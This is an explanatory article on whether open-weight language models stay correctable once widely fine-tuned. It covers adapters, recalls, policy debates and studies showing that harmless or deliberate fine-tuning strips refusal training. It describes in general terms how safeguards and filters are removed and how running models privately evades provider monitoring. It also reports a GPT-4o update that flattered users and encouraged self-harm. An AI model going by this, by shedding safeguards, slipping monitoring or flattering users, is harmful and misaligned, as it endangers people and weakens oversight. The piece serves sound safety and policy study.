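# Can a widely shared AI model remain correctable once thousands of parties fine-tune it?

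## What it takes to correct a model that others have copied

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, change it and share the changed version. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight language models, and people have built thousands of other models from them. If someone finds a fault, the developer can fix its own copy, but it has no access to anyone else's and often doesn't know who has one. Correcting those other copies depends partly on technique and partly on whether the people who hold them want a fix.

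### Weights and the copies people make from them

A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. In training, a program starts with random weights and repeatedly makes small adjustments until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of writing. This first stage, called pre-training, takes most of the computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model without further help from the developer.

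Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new and much smaller data, such as a few thousand medical notes. If it changes all the weights, it produces a complete second set of files, as large as the first. A less demanding method is to train an adapter, a small add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known adapter method, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter stores 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4 per cent as many.

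An adapter is useless without its base model, which is why *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, tells students to name the exact base model and revision when they publish one. A publisher can instead merge the adapter into the base model, so that W + BA becomes the new W and the user downloads a single full-size model. That is convenient, but it leaves no separate base model to replace. Someone who has the adapter as a separate file can at least try using it with a repaired base model.

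Merging, in the more usual sense, combines two or more whole models, most simply by averaging each weight across them. Someone might average a fine-tune that is good at programming with another that is good at Portuguese. The merged model can inherit faults from any of the models it combines. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a laptop.

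All of these products are derivatives, and Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists the same four kinds in its *Model Cards* documentation: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. A quantised copy of a merge of two fine-tunes is not unusual, and three or four strangers may have altered such a model before it reaches the person who runs it.

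### Refusal training and control by the host

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests, either by showing it examples of refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. This training changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned in pre-training stays in the weights. Because refusal comes from fine-tuning, more fine-tuning can remove it, even by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, lists as an accident risk of open release that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Many developers also add separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs. *Open Technical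 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these filters as valuable to release with the weights but trivial for anyone who has the weights to switch off.

The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send requests through an interface, usually an API (a way for their software to connect to the model). In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Claude and GPT as the standard examples. He also distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Some hosts let customers fine-tune their models. The customer's version also runs on the host's machines, so the host can still change it or turn it off.

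A host that controls the machines running a model can respond to a fault in several ways. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to list these responses, orders them from blocking particular users and limiting how often they can call the model, through switching off features and forbidding certain uses, to shutting the model down. It excludes openly released models because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them.

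Casper and colleagues compare a hosted model with an open-weight one, both from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the hosted model, GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

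Many users choose open weights partly because their copies are permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits of open weights a dependable base that "providers can't change or deprecate". A hospital that has spent months checking a model against its own records does not want a supplier to alter it overnight. Any way for a developer to force a correction would therefore also take away the stability that careful users value.

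### Patch, update and recall

The terms used for correcting models come from ordinary software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. For models, it helps to distinguish three forms of correction, illustrated below with invented examples.

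A patch repairs a flaw in copies already in use and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Suppose clinics run an open-weight model that sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. The developer publishes a small file, each clinic adds it to its own copy, and the confusion stops. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar patch for toxic, biased and harmful output. The patch is a learned prefix added before every request. It was 50 tokens (fragments of text) long in the toxicity tests, and it increases Llama 2's 7 billion parameters by 0.003 per cent. It brought the tested models' behaviour close to that of safer reference models. However, each customer has to attach the patch and can easily leave it off.

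An update replaces the copy with a newer version of the model. In the same invented case, the developer retrains the model on better medical data and releases version 2, and the clinics delete version 1 and install the new one. This can fix faults too deep for a patch, but it also changes behaviour that nobody complained about, so every clinic has to test again. Major versions usually come out once or twice a year, according to Arif and colleagues, so clinics may have to live with a known fault for months.

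A recall ends the availability and use of a model. Suppose version 2 turns out to give working instructions for breaking into the control systems of waterworks, and no patch reliably prevents this. The developer takes the files down, asks other sites to do the same and tells every holder to delete their copies. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separates two steps. "Withdrawal" means keeping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means getting it back from those who already have it, taking it out of service or disabling it. For an open-weight model, withdrawal is mostly a matter of asking a few websites to remove the files, but recall in the Act's sense requires the cooperation of everyone who downloaded them.

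### The chain a correction has to pass

Souppaya and Scarfone divide patch management inside an organisation into identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches. They can assume that the organisation knows, or can find out, what software it runs, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot assume this, so the steps for correcting a model are somewhat different.

First, someone has to find the flaw. Bengio and colleagues point out that publishing the weights lets many more people study a model and test it for faults. But the developer no longer sees how people use it, as Tse and colleagues note, so it misses patterns of abuse that a host would spot in its own logs. Derivatives also add flaws of their own, because organisations often take a fine-tuned model from a public site without repeating the safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on repairing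 such models, sets out to measure this risk.

Then the developer, or whoever has the fix, must locate the holder. If anyone can download the model, the developer has no contact details for the people who do. If only approved users can download it, a release option Tse and colleagues describe, the developer knows who those users are but not who later gets copies from them. The developer can also name a newer version on the older model's card, and Hugging Face will then show a banner on that model's page with a link to the newer version. People who visit the page will see the banner, but it won't appear in a program that loads the old files from a local disk.

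The third link is a fix that fits the holder's version. The developer may have stopped working on the model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open systems for AI-driven search, warns that nothing obliges a developer to keep releasing improved versions under the same licence, or at all. Even a developer who does so will normally fix the original, and that fix may not fit a fine-tuned, merged or compressed descendant, because its weights are different.

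Fourth, the holder has to install the fix. Souppaya and Scarfone list good reasons why even well-run organisations delay, such as waiting for a scheduled outage, testing the change and updating other software that depends on the old version. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, whereas a host can roll out a fix to everyone at once.

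Last, the old copy has to fall out of use. The best evidence on this concerns a different sort of flaw, security faults. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged, mostly for files that can run hidden code or for tampered designs. They found 3,757 still named in code, across 5,040 projects, and 419 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of the 24 descendants of one flagged sentiment classifier had moved to a safer file format. These counts may overstate the true exposure, because a name in a public project does not prove that anyone runs the model, and the most frequently named one is a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing. They may also understate it, because the search missed all private code. Still, these were public warnings about plain security faults,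 and they stayed on the original model's page instead of accompanying the copies.

The success rates of the links multiply. Suppose a model has 1,000 derivatives that all inherited the same flaw. That number is plausible, since *Safety Direction Adapter* reports about 2,700 tagged derivatives for just four small base models. The success rates in this table are invented for illustration. Each is the share of derivatives that pass a link, out of those that passed the previous one.

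| Link | Success rate | Derivatives remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw in the derivative | 90% | 900 |
| The developer can locate the holder | 60% | 540 |
| A fix exists that fits the holder's version | 70% | 378 |
| The holder installs it | 50% | 189 |
| The old copy falls out of use | 80% | 151 |

Every rate is at least one half, but their product, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, is about 0.15, so some 849 derivatives keep the flaw. If every link worked 90 per cent of the time, 59 per cent of derivatives would be corrected. To correct nine in ten, each link would have to work about 98 per cent of the time. Improving the weakest link helps most. Perfect installation would double the number of corrected derivatives to 302, while perfect detection would raise it only to 168.

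Multiplying average rates from separate surveys could underestimate how many derivatives get corrected, because real rates tend to rise and fall together. A company that is easy to locate, for example, probably also has staff to install a fix. The table also doesn't measure how much each model is used. If the 151 corrected derivatives include the popular ones, they may account for most conversations. For a hosted model, the last four links shrink to one operation on the provider's own machines, and finding the flaw becomes the main obstacle.

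### Careful and hostile holders

All of this assumes that the holder wants the flaw fixed, as many would. A clinic or a software company gains nothing from a model that gives dangerous advice, and will probably accept a fix that is inexpensive and doesn't break anything. These are the careful holders, although many are merely busy and would accept a correction that took no effort. The harm they cause is accidental, and it falls roughly in proportion to the share of use that a correction reaches. If 1,000 equally used copies each cause one accident a year, correcting 900 of them prevents 900 accidents a year. The remaining 100 accidents matter, but the effort would still be worthwhile.

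Hostile holders want the behaviour that the correction removes. Someone who uses a model to write malware or plan an attack will not install a patch that restores refusals, and will ignore a recall. Even a high rate of compliance gives little protection against this group, because a single surviving copy can supply everyone else. If each of 1,000 holders independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting the model after a recall, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and it rises to 100 per cent if any holder is determined to keep the model.

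People can use a model with its safeguards removed without knowing how to remove them. Tse and colleagues sort those who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with the resources of a model developer, and they worry most about how the tiers interact. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

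A recall can still hinder some hostile users. Bengio and colleagues consider removal from the large hosting sites a significant barrier to casual ones, who may not know where else to look. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need more computing power and expertise than most people have. But a motivated actor who saved the files beforehand still has them after the website takes them down.

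The same person can also welcome one fix and reject another. A novelist who uses an "uncensored" derivative to write crime fiction, and means no harm, would gladly install a fix for garbled output but not one that made the model refuse requests again.

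## Three views on whether a released model can be kept correctable

Almost everyone in the debate over open weights accepts that a developer loses control of a model on the day it publishes the files, but they disagree about what to do about it. The hosting view is that the most dangerous models should stay on their providers' machines, where somebody can still change them. The many-holders view is that the people who hold the copies will find and repair faults better than one company could. Supporters of the preparation view concentrate on the months before release, while the developer still has the only copy. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

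### Keeping the most dangerous models hosted

According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. AISI limits this warning to models with dangerous capabilities, especially those good at breaking into computer systems, and doesn't treat open weights as a mistake in general. Users can run open-weight models without sending data to a provider, and some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, is impossible without the weights.

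A provider's powers also reinforce one another, but only while it keeps the weights private. If a criminal group uses a hosted model to write ransomware, the provider can notice the pattern in its logs, close the accounts, and train a filter on the logged requests to catch the next group sooner.

Logging also deters attackers. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security and mostly argues for wider access, makes this case in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He says attackers who wanted to use a leading model once had to accept that the provider logged everything they did, and that defenders might later find their methods and targets in the logs. He thinks this held many of them back. Then Z.AI published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that can work through long tasks by itself, and attackers could run it in private.

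Another argument for the hosting view is that a provider can host a model for a year before deciding whether to publish it, and publishing can't be undone. In an invented example, the public loses 100 units of benefit from a year's delay, and there is a 2 per cent chance that a year of hosted use would reveal a flaw which would do 10,000 units of harm in an open model. Delay then prevents 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units of harm on average, twice the benefit lost. If defences elsewhere would stop 60 per cent of the harm, delay prevents only 80 units and the provider should publish. Delay also prevents almost no harm if a competitor is going to publish an equally dangerous model next month.

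Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a qualified version of the case in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. He worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which don't reliably do what people intend. He argues that open weights may raise these risks, for much the same reasons AISI gives. But he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he opposes a ban because forbidding American companies to use open models would not stop the people he fears, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness adds to the risk. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, though the obvious answer is to withhold its weights.

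Supporters of open weights describe the losses in much the same terms. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk hosted by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, Casper called the benefits of open models hard to overstate. He then gave a list close to AISI's, and added that the chains of people who modify and republish models are so complex that outsiders struggle to follow them. As an example of present harm, he cited a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that people who make child sexual abuse images prefer open models because these run offline on their own devices, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect the results.

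The hosting view relies on the provider to keep the files secret, since a stolen model is as far beyond correction as a published one. The provider also has to look for misuse and act on what it finds. Finally, withholding the files has to make a difference, which it won't for long if other developers publish models that are nearly as good. In AISI's tests, the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and doesn't claim that hosting protects anyone indefinitely.

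*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example of restraint that may have achieved little. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, was scoring higher than Claude Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As the report acknowledges, the comparison is loose because those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic had in mind.

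### Letting many holders make the repairs

Like AISI, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers, accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, which include Hugging Face, the open research group EleutherAI, and Nathan Lambert's newsletter business, Interconnects AI. The signatories argue that outsiders may never detect a fault in a closed model, whereas researchers and developers everywhere can examine how an open model behaves, look for weaknesses, build safeguards and improve them over time.

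Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, borrow a maxim from open-source software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Their examples are engineers who fine-tune models to remove unwanted behaviour such as censorship, and others who fix bugs in the programs that run the models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. An open community can share these jobs, while the vendor of a closed product has to do them alone. There is some evidence that this also happens with models. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones.

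But the comparison with software only partly holds. Hugging Face is writing mainly about source code, where a programmer can point to the faulty line and maintainers can merge a fix into one shared version. Nobody can find a fault by reading through seven billion weights, and no maintainer merges everyone's fixes to Llama or Qwen into a shared version.

Lambert and Xu's censorship example also shows that people can disagree about what counts as a fault in a model. A developer that deliberately trained its model to avoid certain political subjects would regard removing that training as tampering. The engineer who removes it does much the same technical work as someone who strips out a refusal to write malware. Open weights let each holder correct the model according to their own idea of a fault.

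People who hold this view also distrust the power to correct, because a host that can repair a model for everyone can also damage it or switch it off. An OpenAI update, for example, made GPT-4o flatter its users. Lambert and Xu point to two more events, both from 2026. The American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when people used it to improve someone else's model. Customers who depended on either service had no copy of the model to use instead.

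The signatories of the letter call a handful of closed models "single points of failure" and say intruders can breach them. In a reply to Amodei, the programmer who blogs as antirez expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff are testing a new model or when someone with early access misjudges its power. If he's right, keeping the weights in-house would offer little protection.

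The many-holders view also assumes that open models help defenders at least as much as they help attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, gives several reasons to expect this in computer security. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can use AI to search it for holes before they release it. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, so better tools may help it less than they help defenders. Saxe also doubts that anyone can stop capable models from spreading, because this would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two countries have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

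Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get. A defence would take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines. Saxe's reasons don't apply here, because a software company owns the code it defends and can repair it overnight, while public health authorities have no comparable way to protect a population. The many-holders view could therefore be right about hacking without being right about pandemics.

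Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument makes the state of each copy less important. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they contend that the harm in a request usually depends on information the model doesn't have. A phishing email is an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link in it. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the attacker need not include in the request. A model could refuse every request for a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. If they are right, a derivative that has lost its refusals is often not much more dangerous than one that still has them, and failing to correct it does little harm.

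Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for images of child sexual abuse, because those images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also grant that monitoring may give hosted models an advantage. Monitoring is far easier than building safety into the weights, they say, because an analyst can judge an account by hundreds of requests instead of one. They would require anyone who hosts a model for others to monitor for misuse, even when the weights are open. This requirement would cover users who rent an open model from a commercial service, but not those who run it themselves.

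*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Progress since 2024 has strengthened that reply. The phishing example works because the model writes one innocent-looking piece and has no information about the rest. AISI now tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that carries out such an attack by itself has information about much of what it is doing, so whether it refuses matters more than it did when models mostly wrote text for people to use.

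### Preparing the model before release

Holders of the preparation view agree that release is irreversible, and conclude that the decisive work must happen before it. Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems, ordered by the stages of a model's life. If the developer removes texts about dangerous pathogens before pre-training, someone who later wants the model to have that knowledge has to add it, which is harder than training the model to stop refusing. The developer can then use training methods meant to make safeguards withstand later changes. Before release, testers fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure what it can then do. The developer widens access in stages, so that it can still change course. After release, hidden marks in the weights and methods for recognising a model's ancestry help researchers track the copies.

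Much of this programme is prevention. Careful data handling and durable safeguards leave fewer faults to correct later, and testing helps a developer decide whether to publish the model at all. Tracking helps most with correction itself, because a developer has to find the model's holders before it can offer them a fix.

Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make removal difficult. The preparation view therefore depends on difficulty deterring people, which is more plausible for an impulsive teenager than for a state intelligence service. Casper and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether developers can make removal difficult enough.

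In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute rated two of the available tools above the others. One is selecting training data, which reduces the risk of a release. The other is an audit in which outsiders get full access to the weights and try to bring out the worst the model can do, which measures the risk that remains.

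Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of access, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. Most models could remain fully open. For a scientifically useful model above a danger threshold, only verified researchers would get the weights, much as the medical archives dbGaP and UK Biobank release sensitive records only to approved people who meet security rules. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without getting its weights.

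Casper and colleagues discuss a more technical compromise called split deployment. The developer publishes some of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server, so nobody else can run the whole model. As long as the server remains necessary, the developer can monitor how people use the model and can stop running its part. But the model is slow because the user's machine has to contact the server for every fragment of text, and attackers can reconstruct the hidden part fairly easily if it is small. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare inputs for it, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size.

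All these arrangements preserve the developer's ability to correct the model by postponing openness. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cannot run without the developer's server isn't open-weight in the ordinary sense, and they treat such schemes as stages on the way to full release. The developer gives up its remaining control at full release, so staging is useful if faults are found before then.

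Some developers already delay releasing a model's weights for a short time. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers can also have business reasons for a delay. Lambert and Brand (2026) noted in an October podcast that more and more developers keep a model to themselves for a few weeks before they publish its weights. A few weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but it is a short time to find one that appears only after customers have adapted the model to their own work.

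The Centre for Future Generations also wants common standards, because each developer currently decides for itself what is safe enough. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel give an example from 2025 in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss, fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Petropoulos and colleagues would add shared thresholds for release and stronger protection outside the model, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their view on protection outside the model is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

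So far, developers have put little of the preparation view into practice. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, one from each organisation. Six of the ten developers described some selection of training data for safety, a few of them in only a sentence or so. Only OpenAI reported tests with harmful fine-tuning. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracking. Developers may do more than they report, and the review ended in October 2025, before Z.AI's delay. But Casper and colleagues admit that private companies have limited incentives to build such safeguards, since they pay the whole cost and other people get most of the benefit.

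### Overlaps and changes of mind

The three views are more distinct than the groups of people who hold them. The 22 people who wrote Casper and colleagues' paper include four researchers from AISI, one from FAR.AI and one from Hugging Face. They believe a good future needs both proprietary and open models. They write that some models might enable serious misuse if opened, while others might concentrate power or hinder science if kept closed.

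AISI's 2025 list of tools included not publishing high-risk systems at all, which is the hosting view. EleutherAI, which signed the industry letter, has also worked with AISI and the University of Oxford on removing dangerous material from training data. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules as a promising way to make open weights safer. Özcan and colleagues suspect that some models may eventually become too capable for any degree of openness to be safe, and for those models the preparation view becomes the hosting view.

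Saxe combines positions that other people treat as opposites. He accepts that monitoring deterred attackers and that GLM-5.2 gave them a way to avoid it. He therefore thinks defenders need the best closed models sooner, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, but he also wants American companies to publish stronger open models. He concedes that stronger open models would give attackers more unmonitored capability. He accepts this because he thinks it would be more dangerous for much of the democratic world to run its computers with models under the indirect control of the Chinese government.

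Lambert's view has shifted somewhat. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it to only a few partners. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, Lambert opposed any general ban on open models but admitted that abuse of such abilities might be a red line for open release. He also called it "a total blessing" that open models reach a given capability 6 to 18 months after closed ones. AISI values this gap for a similar reason. By late October, after a run of serious software vulnerabilities, Lambert was publicly asking whether he had underestimated the risk, though he largely stood by his position.

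OpenAI changed its emphasis within days. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. By 27 July, OpenAI had signed the letter defending such models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. This was not quite a reversal, because a company can warn of a danger and oppose a premature restriction without contradicting itself.

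Both sides have financial interests. Axios pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which signed the letter, sell the chips or computing power that people use to run open models. AISI and the Centre for Future Generations have no models to sell, and their positions fall between the two sides.

### Six questions that divide the views

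Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The table gives, for each question, the answer that each view depends on.

| Question | Hosting | Many holders | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a safeguard survives fine-tuning? | Little, even when the fine-tuning is cheap | Little may survive, if careful holders notice the loss and can restore what they need | Enough to matter, or else safeguards fail because developers add them too late in training |
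| Can training make safeguards resist later changes? | No, or so weakly that attackers can afford to break them | It need not, but any resistance must leave room for honest repairs | Yes, at least for a few dangerous abilities and without spoiling the rest of the model |
| How many derivatives can anyone trace? | Too few, and the harmful ones least of all | Enough for holders to hear of faults in the models they built on | Most of them, even after merging and compression |
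| Does a fix to the original reach its derivatives? | Seldom, compared with a hosted model | Often, because holders adopt one another's repairs or make their own | Often, if the developer planned for it before release |
| Can a developer withdraw a released model? | No, whereas a host can | No, and careful users are better off for it | Partly, by stopping before the last stage or by slowing the spread afterwards |
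| How much harm does an uncorrected copy do? | A great deal, for at least some models | Less than defenders prevent with the same tools | It varies, and tests before release can identify the worst cases |

Some of these answers matter more to one view than to another. Supporters of hosting could accept that training makes safeguards last fairly well and still want some models kept closed, though fewer. Their case would suffer much more if uncorrected copies did little harm, or if open models caught up so fast that hosting gained no useful time.

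On the many-holders view, lasting safeguards matter little and could even get in the way. Training that stops a stranger from removing a refusal might also stop a clinic from correcting a dosage error. But this view depends on holders sharing their repairs. If each holder fixes only its own copy, holders repeat one another's work, and those without the skill to make a repair go without it.

The preparation view depends on every row, although partial success would often be enough. A safeguard that holds against ordinary users is worth having even if a professional team can break it, as long as the team doesn't share the result. If the team publishes a copy with the safeguard removed, the developer needs a way to trace it and get it taken down, so it relies on its tracking and on the hosting sites as much as on its training.

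How reliably a released model must be correctable depends on how much harm its derivatives could do. A derivative that writes clumsy spam can go uncorrected for years and do little harm, and few people in any of the three camps would put much effort into recalling it. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, correcting nearly all the copies might not be enough.

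## How much of a safeguard survives fine-tuning

A clinic that fine-tunes a chat model on harmless data can accidentally make it answer dangerous requests that the original refused. Fine-tuning intended to remove those refusals does so far more reliably. Researchers have studied both cases closely since 2023 and found the accidental loss of safeguards much harder to predict than deliberate removal.

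### Why refusal is easy to lose

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge of poisons and computer viruses in place. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that three well-known methods of safety training made only minimal changes to the weights.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal as a routing step near the model's output. Earlier layers register that a request is harmful, and the last layers turn that signal into a refusal. Guo and colleagues found that after a little harmless fine-tuning, models that had refused almost every harmful request gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7 per cent of them, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 per cent.

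After fine-tuning, the internal signal for a refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for a helpful answer grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying internal states between the original and fine-tuned versions showed that the late layers determined whether the model refused.

Fisher information, which measures how much a model's output changes when its weights change slightly, helps explain why so little training is enough to weaken a safeguard. Let λ₁ be the sensitivity to changes in the most sensitive direction, λ₂ in the next, and so on. The ratio λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ₆₄) then shows how far a behaviour depends on a single direction. Across the model's blocks of weights, this share was 49 per cent for refusals and 27 per cent for science questions. Refusals depend more on a single direction, which makes them easier to disturb by accident.

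The safeguard is also easy to restore. In the same experiments, a few safety examples brought refusals back, and a fixed refusal-style opening halved the unsafe answers without any change to the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion, that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it.

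Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. For each original model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal state and separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart the two groups of requests were, relative to the spread within each group. At the end of the user's request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97 per cent of the original separation, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the rest.

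A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. Still, both studies suggest that a holder whose model has accidentally lost its refusals needs to repair only a small part of the model's behaviour and doesn't have to reteach it what is dangerous.

### Accidental loss

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same in Llama 2 and Mistral, which gave more harmful answers after training on school maths, sentiment classification, and code.

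Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes. The type of data made a large difference. Among adapters for seven of the models, training on general instructions and answers weakened refusal in 54 of 63 cases, with median rises of 15 to 22 points depending on the dataset. Training on school maths or medical exam questions weakened it in only 3 of 42 cases, all of them the same model trained on maths. Full fine-tuning did more damage than adapters. After it, two models that had answered fewer than 4 per cent of harmful requests answered between 41 and 84 per cent.

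Chance also affected the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, the share of harmful requests answered varied by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Someone who repeats a training recipe that was safe last time may get a different result.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same maths dataset that left its refusals intact in Cao and colleagues' runs. Different training settings or scoring methods could explain the conflict. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety scores after fine-tuning vary, often substantially, with the random seed, the data, the base model and the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

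The strongest challenge to the general finding comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. On the four datasets with checkable answers, harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two through the data and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average. The two largest were about as safe as before, and one that started with a poor record had improved. The choice of test could also reverse the result. After maths training, one Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

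They also found that some apparent loss of safety is really a loss of fluency. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered the safety questions the same way, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. One such model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27 to 49 per cent, but much of that rise is probably measurement error.

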